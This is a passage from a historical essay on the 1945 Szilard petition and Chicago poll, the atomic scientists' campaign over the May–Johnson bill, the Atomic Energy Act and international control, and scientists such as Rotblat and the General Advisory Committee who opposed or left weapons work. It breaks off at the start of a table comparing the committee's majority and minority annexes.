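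Wigner carried a copy to the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which had a pilot plutonium plant. Eighteen scientists there endorsed the July 3 draft with a different ending. They wanted Japan to have convincing warnings of a new weapon and America's allies to share responsibility for using it. Another 67 signed a separate statement asking the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), military authorities then stopped the petition from circulating there because it implied that the project had a usable weapon.

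The frequent claim that about 150 people signed Szilard's petition probably comes from adding 70, 67 and 18, which gives 155. Howard Gest, a young chemist who signed at Oak Ridge, argues in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that all the versions carried essentially the same message. They all asked for restraint, but a demonstration and a public statement of terms are different requests, and a government could have granted either without the other.

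Two other Oak Ridge scientists, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counter-petition. They wanted the bomb used immediately to save American lives, predicted that it would become an "everyday implement of war" like earlier weapons, and accused Szilard of endangering the project's security.

### Szilard's moral appeal

Szilard circulated the July 3 draft with a letter explaining why it left out strategy. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he wrote that there were many arguments of expediency for and against using the bomb, but that weighing them would take a thorough analysis of America's position after the war, which a short petition could not provide. He thought the chance of influencing events might be small, but he wanted a large number of scientists to state their moral opposition "clearly and unmistakably".

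He then compared the scientists with ordinary Germans, whom many of his colleagues blamed for not protesting against their country's acts during the war. Szilard found the excuse that protest would have done no good hardly acceptable, even from people who would have risked their lives and liberty by protesting. The scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge of the project.

In Berlin in the early 1930s, Szilard noticed that when Germans were asked to oppose something, they replied that it would do little good and they would only lose their influence. He concluded that Hitler would meet no resistance. When the Chicago chemists wanted to decide whether to use the bomb by counting lives, he recognized the same habit of judging an act only by its results.

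The Germans Szilard remembered had doubted that protest would work, whereas the chemists doubted that the bombing would be wrong. His comparison gives people a reason to speak up if they already think an act is wrong, but it can't show that the act is wrong. His petition also allowed for the bomb's use if Japan refused the surrender terms, even though the women and children in a Japanese city would be no more to blame after their government refused than before.

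The petition was not as purely moral as Szilard claimed, since it also warned about the precedent America would set and the danger to American cities. But it left out most of the strategic argument, which allowed people who disagreed about strategy to sign it. In a letter to Compton on July 19, Szilard explained that some signers feared that using the bomb would start an arms race with Russia, while others wanted an early demonstration because secrecy would make other countries distrustful.

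### Teller's reply

One published copy of Teller's letter declining to help Szilard is dated July 4, but *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) cites a copy dated July 2. On either date, Teller was answering Szilard's original position, not the milder petition.

Teller wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, and that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He saw no chance of outlawing any one weapon. The only hope was to abolish war, and people might support that if they knew what the next war would be like. He thought that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for teaching them. His argument about the scientists' standing can be set out in steps:

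1. Having made a weapon gives scientists no special right to a say in its use.
2. That decision belongs to the people as a whole.
3. The people can decide only if they know the facts.
4. Secrecy keeps the facts from them.
5. Scientists should therefore try to end the secrecy, and should not try to influence how the weapon is used.

Teller's argument supports the duty to end secrecy, but not staying silent about using the bomb on Japan. The public could not decide about a weapon it had never heard of, and he expected the secrecy to end only when the military situation permitted. If he kept quiet until then, the few officials who knew about the bomb would make the decision. He even proposed to inform the public by using the bomb, though he thought the public should decide whether to use it.

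In the petition, Szilard asked the president to consider an argument and left the decision to him. A defender of Teller could say that the people had already delegated such decisions to their elected government, which has to keep some secrets in wartime, but the petition respected that arrangement. Teller also gave an opinion on the bomb's use when he suggested that using it in combat might be the best way to educate people.

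Szilard drew the opposite conclusion from the same secrecy, writing that the public's ignorance increased the scientists' responsibility because they were "a sample of the population" and the only part of it able to take a position. They were a poor sample, since nearly all were scientists and many were refugees or close colleagues of refugees. They could speak only for themselves and could not tell Truman what the public would have wanted.

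Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of his letter with a note saying he believed they agreed, at least on the main points. Decades later, Teller told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition at Los Alamos by saying that scientists had no business applying political pressure, and that he was ashamed of having listened. Oppenheimer himself had signed the Scientific Panel's advice to use the bomb only weeks before Teller sent the note. The note casts some doubt on Teller's later account, because it reads as if he was pleased to agree. In his memoirs, Teller concluded that Szilard had been right about scientists' special responsibility, and that Oppenheimer had been right that scientists knew too little about politics. He also thought the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to Truman. Wellerstein says that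 nobody on the project put any technical effort into planning such a demonstration.

### The poll

While Szilard was collecting signatures, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. According to *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945), Daniels took the questions in person to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups one at a time. Each voter put the number of the option closest to their view in an envelope. Daniels collected 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the scientific staff he polled, and destroyed the copies of the questions.

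Voters in the Chicago poll picked the procedure closest to their own choice for using "any new weapons that may develop" in the war with Japan. Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists We Might Not Need to Observe* reprints the question.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender", with as few American casualties as possible | 23 | 15% |
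| "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then a "renewed opportunity for surrender before full use of the weapon is employed" | 69 | 46% |
| Give "an experimental demonstration in this country, with representatives of Japan present", then "a new opportunity for surrender before full use of the weapons is employed" | 39 | 26% |
| "Withhold military use of the weapons, but make public experimental demonstration of their effectiveness" | 16 | 11% |
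| Keep "all development of our new weapons" as secret as possible, and do not use them during the war | 3 | 2% |

People have drawn different conclusions from these votes. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, added the top two rows and concluded that 61% favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. As Gest notes, *U.S. News & World Report* added the two middle options that offered Japan another chance to surrender, and found 72% in favor of a demonstration. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, puts support for a demonstration at over 80%, which also counts those who wanted a demonstration but no military use. In the same poll, 87% accepted full use of the bomb, either at once or after Japan had turned down another chance to surrender.

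The phrase "military demonstration" was ambiguous. Kirstein points out that it could mean a limited attack on a military target with few civilian deaths, but that people often used it as a euphemism for bombing targets of every kind. The rest of the ballot clarifies it a little. Another option offered an "experimental" demonstration in the United States, so a "military" one in Japan presumably meant attacking a target. But it was also supposed to come before "full use", which suggests something less than destroying a city. The most natural reading is a limited attack followed by a pause, which differs from both a harmless display and the plan the government carried out.

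Compton saw no conflict with that plan. He told Nichols that the most popular option matched his own preference, although he too had signed the panel's advice to use the bomb directly. The voters may have understood that option differently, but nobody asked them. The ballot also left out Szilard's request to publish the surrender terms first, so the poll doesn't measure how many scientists agreed with the petition. The wording favored immediate military use, the only option described as saving American lives, yet just 15% chose it.

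The date of the vote is uncertain too. The published copy of Daniels's memo gives "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but July 18 was a Wednesday. If he had the weekday right, the vote must have taken place on July 12 or July 19. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) places the poll before the first test explosion on July 16. The poll's reference to weapons "that may develop" also fits a time when nobody knew whether the bomb would work. July 12 is therefore more likely, which would mean the scientists voted before Szilard finished his milder petition.

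### How the petition failed to reach Truman

Szilard gave the petition to Compton on July 19, with the signed copy in a sealed envelope meant only for someone authorized to open the president's mail. Compton passed it to Nichols on July 24, along with the poll results. Nichols sent everything to Groves by military courier the next day.

Nichols recommended forwarding the papers to Truman "with the proper comments". He thought this would help keep scientists with political ideas within official channels, and he claimed that the papers as a whole supported the existing plans. But Groves held them for a week. He sent them to Stimson's office on August 1, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Stimson's assistant Harrison put them in a secret file. Stimson was back in Washington, but Truman was at the Potsdam conference.

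In May 1946 Captain Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's former secretary, recorded three reasons for not sending the petition on: the proper authorities had already decided whether to use the bomb, the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and Truman was out of the country. Arneson also said the petition urged that the bomb not be used in the war, but left out its condition. His point about timing was probably accurate, and Gest doubts that a last-minute petition could have stopped the project's momentum. His point about the panel was weaker, because its members had sided against the people who wanted a demonstration.

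After Hiroshima, Szilard told the Army that he was declassifying the petition, and at first nobody objected. When he told the White House that he planned to publish it, Groves had it made secret again. In a letter classified "Secret", an intelligence officer explained that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project that might have slowed the work. Teller had been right that the government would soon tell the public about the bomb, but the Army did not release the petition until the late 1950s.

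### Groves, Szilard and the signers

On July 4, the date of Szilard's covering letter, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, who had once employed Szilard at Oxford. Groves asked what Cherwell and Szilard had discussed when they met in Washington in May 1943, and said that Szilard had not cooperated wholeheartedly on security. Dannen (1995), in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, argues that if Szilard had revealed secrets at that meeting, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act.

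Cherwell's reply did not help Groves. He remembered that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness", and that Szilard had refused to discuss a technical point because he now worked for the American government. He recalled that Szilard had mostly worried about an arms race. Groves had distrusted Szilard for years and did not mention the petition in his letter, so the petition may not have prompted it.

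Officials also kept track of the people who signed. Two undated lists in the government's files give the signers' jobs, sort them into "Important" and "Not Important", and in many cases record when they left the project. Dannen, who dates the lists to late 1945 and late 1946, thinks it reasonable to conclude that officials used them to retaliate. Kirstein sees them as evidence of intrusive surveillance but found no sign of a purge. Kirstein's reading is safer, because the lists don't show what officials did with the information. An official who wanted to play down the petition would also have had reason to work out how many of its signers mattered.

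The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that few of the signers kept working on weapons after the war, because many could not get security clearances and others had moral objections. It gives no figures for either group, and many wartime scientists would have returned to universities anyway. Szilard had told his colleagues that they risked nothing worse than official displeasure. He fared reasonably well himself, but he was famous, and many of the others were just starting their careers. A handwritten note attached to the later list is dated July 2, 1947, nearly two years after the scientists signed.

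## The atomic scientists' campaign for control, 1945 to 1951

After Hiroshima, the bomb project's scientists no longer had to rely on secret reports and petitions, and over the next year many of them took their warnings to Congress and the public. They helped defeat a bill that they feared would leave atomic research under military control, and in 1946 Congress gave the work to a civilian agency. Most of them cared more about international control, which would have put atomic energy everywhere under an authority with powers of inspection, but they failed to achieve it.

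### How the scientists organized

Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations soon after the bombings. At first they said little in public, because the War Department had asked them, as Szilard put it, for "the greatest possible reserve". They began to speak out in October 1945, when a bill on atomic energy went to Congress. By the end of the month, people from all the main laboratories had gathered in Washington and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. It later admitted other scientists and engineers and became the Federation of American Scientists.

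Most members were young researchers whom nobody in Washington had consulted during the war. Drueding notes in *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004) that only six of the 23 delegates at the Federation's office that November were 35 or older. Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Lawrence, who had advised the government to use the bomb, stayed out.

The Federation lobbied Congress, with one secretary to help, while other groups did most of the work of educating the public. In December 1945 the Chicago group started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, edited by Rabinowitch, for lay readers as well as scientists. Its circulation reached about 16,000 within a year. The National Committee on Atomic Information, which the Federation set up with eleven civilian groups, sent speakers and pamphlets to churches, unions and women's clubs.

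The campaign's money came largely from the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. Daniel Melcher, who ran the information committee, and Harold Oram, a New York fundraiser, thought donors would respond to a famous name, so in the spring of 1946 they went to Princeton to see Einstein. He became chairman of the Emergency Committee, and its first appeal brought in nearly $100,000. Because of its tax status, the Emergency Committee could pay for education but not for lobbying. By September the Federation was $10,000 in debt, while the Emergency Committee had plenty of money.

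### The May–Johnson bill

The War Department had drafted the bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced on October 3, 1945. A part-time commission would have overseen a full-time administrator and a deputy. The commission would have had custody of ores, plants, patents and technical information, and power over research at any scale that involved splitting atoms or turning one element into another. Anyone who broke its security rules could have faced ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, or thirty years for passing on secrets with the intent to endanger the country.

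Opponents called this military control, which was only partly fair. The bill allowed military officers in the top two jobs but did not require them. People at Chicago expected an Army man as administrator and a Navy man as his deputy, with part-time commissioners too busy to supervise them. Oppenheimer, who supported the bill, told a congressional committee that "you could do almost anything under that bill" and that a wise commission would have almost complete freedom. That freedom was also a reason to oppose the bill, because critics who had worked under General Groves for three years would have to trust whoever got the jobs.

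They also objected to the secrecy and to the impression the bill would make abroad. Howard Curtis of Oak Ridge thought a foreign scientist who read it would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way". The bill made no provision for a future international agreement. Szilard complained that nobody could sensibly discuss the bill's machinery while some people thought it was for building power plants and others thought it was for bombing Russia before Russia bombed America.

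May allowed one day of hearings, on October 9, and the witnesses all supported the bill. Two days later Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram endorsing it. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist who was visiting Chicago when the bill arrived there, wrote that his confidence in the project's leaders was shaken and that he believed "these worthy men were duped". Scientists at Los Alamos were slower to turn against the bill. Oppenheimer had let them talk freely with one another during the war, and many were still loyal to him. Opposition was much stronger at Chicago and Oak Ridge, where the Army had limited what researchers could discuss with one another.

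The protests led to a second day of hearings, at which Szilard and Anderson testified. The laboratories agreed to send people to meet senators three times a week, according to the science writer Daniel Garisto. They also gave dinners for politicians and taught them physics. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labor federation, joined the scientists in calling for civilian control. The bill had failed by December.

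The scientists had help from politicians with their own reasons to object. According to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*, the organized opposition slowed the bill, but Senator Arthur Vandenberg held it up in the Senate with a parliamentary maneuver. One of Truman's aides also sent him a list of the bill's faults. But without the protests, Congress might well have passed the bill before anyone outside the War Department had studied it.

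### What the scientists got from the Act of 1946

On December 20, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill that included much of what the scientists wanted. In *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, Truman (1946) backed a commission made up "exclusively of civilians" and asked for "genuine freedom to conduct independent research". On February 16, news broke of a spy ring in Canada that had passed atomic information to the Soviet Union, and letters to Congress supporting McMahon's bill almost stopped. Groves announced that more about the bomb had leaked in four weeks, through Senate hearings and the loose talk of irresponsible scientists, than in the entire war.

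Vandenberg then proposed a military board with the right to look into everything the commission did. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington, won the support of General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, and got the board limited to military matters. Some of his colleagues thought he could have won more concessions. Committees kept tightening the secrecy rules through the spring, but the Federation's leaders decided to work for the bill's passage despite their objections. Truman signed it on August 1.

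| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Part-time commission; officers may hold the top two posts | Full-time civilian commission | Five full-time civilians, plus a military committee that can appeal through the service secretaries to the president |
| Information | Commission may keep anything secret | Open unless the commission restricts it | Secret in listed fields unless the commission releases it |
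| Heaviest penalty for passing secrets | 30 years and $300,000 | No more than under the Espionage Act | Death, if the offender meant to injure the United States and a jury recommends it |
| International agreements | Not mentioned | Override the law | Override the law |

The scientists had protested against ten-year prison terms, but the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* allowed execution. It made secret all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their fuel or generating power from it, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. It also barred exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. Before anyone could see secret data, the FBI had to report on their "character, associations, and loyalty".

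The scientists also made gains. Congress told the commission to support outside research, distribute nuclear material for it as widely as practicable, and attach no secrecy conditions beyond those already in law. Nine civilians would advise the commission on scientific questions. The museum concludes that the Act relaxed restrictions on sharing knowledge, whereas the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* describes it as a continuation of the project's "comprehensive, rigid controls". The Federation's description is closer to the text of the law on weapons, fuel and power, but the museum's fits better for work such as medical research with radioactive materials.

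The new Atomic Energy Commission continued bomb production under civilian control, in amounts that the president approved each year. Wellerstein explains in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, that the commission kept almost the whole stockpile under Truman, out of fear that the military might use the weapons too soon, but that the armed forces had custody of nearly all of them from Eisenhower's presidency on.

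### Were they protecting their own research?

A skeptic could describe the campaign as a profession defending its working conditions. Garisto writes that many physicists thought the May–Johnson bill threatened their entire discipline. Szilard and Anderson told Congress that the bill would keep young people out of the field. Opposition was also strongest where wartime secrecy had bothered scientists most, and they won the fight in which their own laboratories had the most at stake.

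The scientists replied that secrecy would hurt voters as well as physicists. If the government could hide everything to do with atomic energy, citizens could not judge its decisions, and officials would have an excuse to make more of them in private. The argument is a good one, though it also suited scientists who wanted to publish.

The scientists' actions are better evidence of their motives. Oppenheimer wanted the May–Johnson bill passed quickly so that nuclear physicists could get back to work, and a scientist who cared only about research funding had reason to agree with him. But in 1946 the Federation accepted harsher secrecy in order to get a civilian commission, an odd choice for people whose main concern was freedom to publish. Some scientists then proposed measures that would have greatly set back their own field. A group in New York proposed that the United States stop making bombs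 and bomb material while it negotiated. Szilard suggested that all nations give up atomic power for ten to fifteen years to make inspection easier. Research freedom was clearly one of the scientists' motives in 1945, but it cannot explain these proposals.

### The plans for international control

In early 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary, asked a board of advisers for a plan. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power agency, chaired the board, and Oppenheimer was its chief scientist. Oppenheimer gave the other members a two-day course in nuclear physics and then persuaded them to recommend a single plan, largely his own.

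An international Atomic Development Authority would run every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. The board did not think that inspectors alone could catch a government cheating in plants it was allowed to operate. If nobody but the authority could operate such plants, the existence of a national one would prove a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The authority would also do research, partly so that its scientists kept up with new discoveries and partly because good scientists would not take a job that was all policing.

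The plan relied in part on "denaturing", or contaminating nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs, much as the Franck Report had suggested. Many scientists doubted that this would work, and Groves appointed a committee that included Oppenheimer to check. It found that reversing the process would take special plants and years of work. But the committee warned that if a country might already have such plants, it would be unwise to count on even one year's notice.

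The movement's scientists were delighted with the Acheson–Lilienthal report. William Higinbotham, a Los Alamos physicist who became the Federation's chairman, remembered that they "clasped the new bible" and "went out to ring doorbells". Their hopes soon faded, and Oppenheimer told Higinbotham "We're lost", because Truman and Secretary of State Byrnes had chosen Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations.

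Baruch kept the international authority but put much more stress on punishing violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days after he spoke, on June 19, 1946, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that every country promise not to make, keep or use atomic weapons, and destroy any it had within three months. Gromyko left the means of enforcement vague and refused to give up the veto.

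Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to scrap its bombs before anyone had settled how to inspect the Soviet Union. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its veto while the Americans still had bombs. Nine of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission favored Baruch's plan, but it could not work without the Soviet Union.

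On July 1, soon after the talks began, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Oppenheimer had argued in a May letter to Truman that the tests would teach little, and had mentioned doubts about holding them when plans for abolishing the weapon had barely begun. The test also undercut the scientists' publicity, because only two of the 73 ships sank at once, and newspapers suggested that the bomb was less terrible than people had been told.

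In September 1946, scientists from several countries, including the Soviet Union, agreed that there was no technical barrier to controlling atomic energy, but they deliberately did not address whether control was politically feasible. The movement had always hoped that people who shared the same facts would reach the same conclusions. The scientists had done so on the technical question, but the political question mattered more and remained unsettled. By March 1947 the scientists' groups had nearly given up on the talks, and a year later the UN commission declared a deadlock.

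### A publicity campaign built on fear

When the campaign began, the scientists' views were far from the public's. In an October 1945 poll, only 17% of Americans wanted the UN Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs, and 85% approved of the bombings of Japan, according to Melillo's *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*. The 17% figure shows how few people were ready to hand the bomb to the new United Nations, but it doesn't measure support for the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, which had not yet been written.

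The scientists tried to change people's minds by describing what an atomic war would be like. In *One World or None*, a one-dollar book that the Federation put together in March 1946, the physicist Philip Morrison described what he had seen in the ruins of Hiroshima as if it had happened in New York, because Americans would find that easier to picture. The book sold nearly 100,000 copies. A short film of the same name showed a map of Chicago covered with circles of crosses.

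In November 1946 the Emergency Committee opened a campaign to raise a million dollars and spread what it called six statements of fact. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) printed them in full:

1. Bombs can be made cheaply and in large numbers, and will become more destructive.
2. There is no military defense against them, and none is to be expected.
3. Other nations can rediscover the secret processes by themselves.
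4. Preparing for atomic war is futile and will ruin the social order.
5. If war comes, the bombs will be used and will "surely destroy our civilization".
6. The only solution is international control and, in the end, the elimination of war.

The first three statements are technical claims, and they have held up fairly well. The Soviet Union had a bomb within three years. The other three are political forecasts, and the builders of the bomb knew little more about politics than anyone else. Countries have prepared for atomic war for decades without the collapse that the fourth statement predicted. Labeling all six as facts gave the forecasts the same authority as the technical claims.

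The Federation also went to the Advertising Council, an industry group that had produced wartime propaganda. From late summer 1946, announcers on programs such as *Quiz Kids* and *Amos 'n' Andy* read out messages about atomic energy. One announcer told listeners that ignorance might be bliss, but in this case it was "a keg of dynamite" and they were sitting on it. He then advised them to read newspapers, form discussion groups and stay informed. The scientists could not afford the pamphlet planned to accompany the broadcasts. McMahon's bill had already become law, so listeners had no pending vote to write to Congress about.

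Melillo blames this lack of anything to do, the shortage of money and the scientists' quarrels for a missed chance to prevent the arms race. In her view, public pressure might have made Truman negotiate further. She is persuasive about the advertising but less so about the arms race. Truman's government had already proposed international control on terms the leading scientists mostly agreed with, and better radio advertising in America would not have changed Stalin's mind. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist on the Emergency Committee, said in July 1947 that atomic scientists generally approved of the American plan and thought the Soviet alternative unworkable, according to TIME's *Atomic Age* (1947).

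Urey also predicted that once the Russians could make atomic bombs, war would be inevitable. That forecast failed.

### How others judged the scientists

The scientists got a hearing that few young researchers ever get because they had built the bomb. One writer of the time described them as "men almost from a different planet, politically speaking", and in 1948 a legal scholar credited these "political unknowns" with a major part in the Act. Physicists still benefit from that reputation. Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) say in *Once More Into the Breach* that their profession inherited a special credibility on nuclear weapons, "perhaps more than we deserve".

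Critics accepted the scientists' expertise but denied that it extended to politics. The broadcaster Elmer Davis, reviewing *One World or None*, found the contributors convincing in their own field but complained of their "terrifying unawareness of politics". Compton thought scientists should make clear that they were speaking as citizens when they commented on political questions. In private he told his brother that "some of our scientific boys" had muddied the waters by airing their views with congressmen, though he had testified about the same bill himself. About two hundred supporters of the May–Johnson bill in the Los Angeles area, including Oppenheimer, signed a letter as "private citizens", but his name probably still gave it extra weight in Washington.

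Truman's opinion of Oppenheimer is famous, but much of the story behind it is unreliable. The two men met on October 25, 1945, with Secretary of War Robert Patterson. Truman asked when the Russians would have a bomb. Oppenheimer said he did not know, and Truman said they never would. Oppenheimer then said something about blood on his hands. Nobody recorded the conversation, so the historian Bill Black compared the surviving versions in *Blood on Our Hands* (Contingent Magazine, 2023).

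The two best sources for the meeting both go back to Truman. In May 1946, he forwarded Oppenheimer's letter about the Bikini tests to Acheson and called Oppenheimer a "cry baby" scientist who had spent most of the meeting wringing his hands. That December, Truman told the new Atomic Energy Commission he had replied that the blood was on his own hands, not Oppenheimer's, and "to let me worry about that". Acheson's version, in which Truman says never to bring "that damn fool" back, dates from 1969, and Acheson wrongly remembered being in the room. Neither 1946 source mentions Truman offering Oppenheimer a handkerchief to wipe his hands, and Black doubts that he did. One biographer, who had interviewed Oppenheimer, has Truman saying more kindly that it would all come out in the wash.

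Truman's contempt for Oppenheimer is well documented from the spring after their meeting, but he may have been polite at the meeting itself. His contempt did not stop him from withdrawing his support for the May–Johnson bill within weeks. Melillo suggests that Oppenheimer's failure with Truman drove the scientists to appeal to the public, but they had begun fighting the bill more than two weeks before the meeting.

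### The investigations

In July 1946, while the House was considering McMahon's bill, Representative J. Parnell Thomas read out a report on supposed subversion at Oak Ridge. He warned that the scientists there favored some form of world government and civilian control, and admitted to communicating with people abroad. All of this was true, and according to the magazine Inkstick, four Oak Ridge scientists had been writing to 154 prominent people, mostly in America and Britain, to ask how a world government might be set up.

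Higinbotham was alarmed and began looking for communists in the movement himself. Drueding, drawing on Jessica Wang's research in FBI files, reports that two people from the Federation, probably Higinbotham and a colleague, told the attorney general on July 26 that they feared a communist takeover. Two days later the executive committee of the National Committee on Atomic Information fired Melcher, who had helped recruit Einstein, and said publicly that it needed someone with a bigger name. Thirteen of the fourteen staff members resigned.

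The physicist Edward Condon left the Emergency Committee shortly afterward, insisting that he neither approved nor disapproved of Melcher's dismissal. His caution did not protect him from Thomas, who now chaired the House Committee on Un-American Activities. On March 1, 1948, in a report that relied on innuendo, Thomas called Condon, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security", as recounted in Physics Today's *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*. The committee never proved anything against Condon, but the suspicion followed him for the rest of his career.

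Less famous people had more to fear from the clearance rules in the Act, which the scientists had helped to pass. Lilienthal, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in his diary that investigators reported a belief in international control of atomic energy as "derogatory information". International control had been American policy in 1946. Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954.

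### Why the movement declined

Historians blame the campaign's failure on the Cold War, repression, quarrels among the scientists and poor campaigning. The UN talks had stalled by the end of 1946, before most of the loyalty cases, so repression in America cannot explain why international control failed. A better explanation is the dispute between the American and Soviet governments, which also left the movement without a goal it could plausibly reach.

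The quarrels mostly came later, as people looked for other proposals to support. Some wanted full world government and others wanted patience with the UN, while Urey came to favor a union of countries willing to give up some sovereignty for protection against totalitarian states. A month after Urey declared the talks hopeless, Einstein (1947) was still urging Americans, in *Letter from Albert Einstein for the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists*, to understand why the Russians distrusted foreigners. In April 1948 only eight of the Emergency Committee's twelve members would sign a statement calling for more education and continued faith in the UN. Oram warned that he could not raise money without an agreed position, and the committee stopped fundraising that June.

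Repression better explains the silence that followed. In 1945 the scientists had claimed a duty to speak about policy, but by 1949 some were declining to comment on it as "outside their field of competence". According to *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a Physics World review of Wang's history of the period, she argues, or at least implies, that it did not have to turn out this way. That seems right about the scientists' careers and their willingness to speak, but more doubtful about the arms race. Without the investigations, the Federation could have kept calling for international control after 1948, but such control would still have required Soviet agreement.

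The Emergency Committee dissolved in September 1951. It had spent some of its last money on the Bulletin, which outlived it.

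## Weapon scientists who left or opposed the hydrogen bomb

The scientists who went to Congress in 1945 had already finished the weapon they were warning about, but others had to decide whether to keep working on one. Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project in 1944, before the bomb was finished. In 1949 Oppenheimer and other government advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that gets energy from fusing light atoms. Hans Bethe also opposed it but then helped build it. In the Soviet Union, Andrei Sakharov designed hydrogen bombs while warning that testing them would kill people.

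### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat was a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team because he wanted the Allies to be able to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he describes a "disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when General Groves came to dinner at the house where Rotblat was lodging and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt that this was a betrayal of an ally, as thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. He wrote this some forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words, but they fit Groves's testimony at a 1954 hearing that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge of the bomb project.

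Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he expected. In late 1944 Rotblat realized that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to go home.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany, but they stayed. The reason they gave him most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and they thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan and put the question off until peacetime. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that even these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. His estimate is rough because it relies on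 conversations he had before he gave notice and long afterward.

When James Chadwick, the head of the British team, passed on Rotblat's request to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed him a thick file. It accused Rotblat of planning to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been meeting somebody in Santa Fe for reasons unrelated to the project. He had Chadwick's permission, but the meetings broke a security rule. The agents had dated the conversations they reported, so Rotblat could easily show that the conversations were invented. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. A box containing all his research notes and letters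 had disappeared on the train to New York.

Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail. Rotblat left because the one purpose he accepted for the bomb no longer applied. He had not decided that building an atomic bomb was always wrong, and he later admitted that he might work on one again in a similar situation.

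### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

Teller had worked on the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", for much of the war, and in 1945 the Scientific Panel recommended studying it further. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, made the question urgent. Teller, Lawrence and the Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez pressed for an all-out effort. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, which had nine civilian members and had been established by the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Eight members met in Washington at the end of October. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden.

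No member of the General Advisory Committee was willing to endorse a high-priority effort on the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, but the committee did not object to nuclear weapons in general. Its report of October 30, 1949, called for more bomb material and for atomic weapons that armies could use on the battlefield. It also backed "boosted" atomic bombs, which use a little fusion fuel to increase their power.

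The committee estimated that a concerted effort had a "better than even chance" of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, though it warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. A working design would have no upper limit to its power, because builders could keep adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. A bomb that an aircraft could carry might devastate hundreds of square miles. The committee concluded that nobody could use such a weapon only on military targets, and that using it would take the "policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

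A few months later, Bethe (1950) worked out the effects of a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The radius of severe blast damage grows with the cube root of the power, so it would increase from one mile to ten. The radius of fatal burns grows with the square root, so it would increase about thirtyfold, to 20 miles or more. Bethe chose the figure of a thousand for the sake of argument, but the first deliverable hydrogen bomb the United States tested, in 1954, was about that powerful.

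The committee's members agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong but disagreed about what the United States should promise, so they attached two separate statements.

| | Majority annex | Minority annex |
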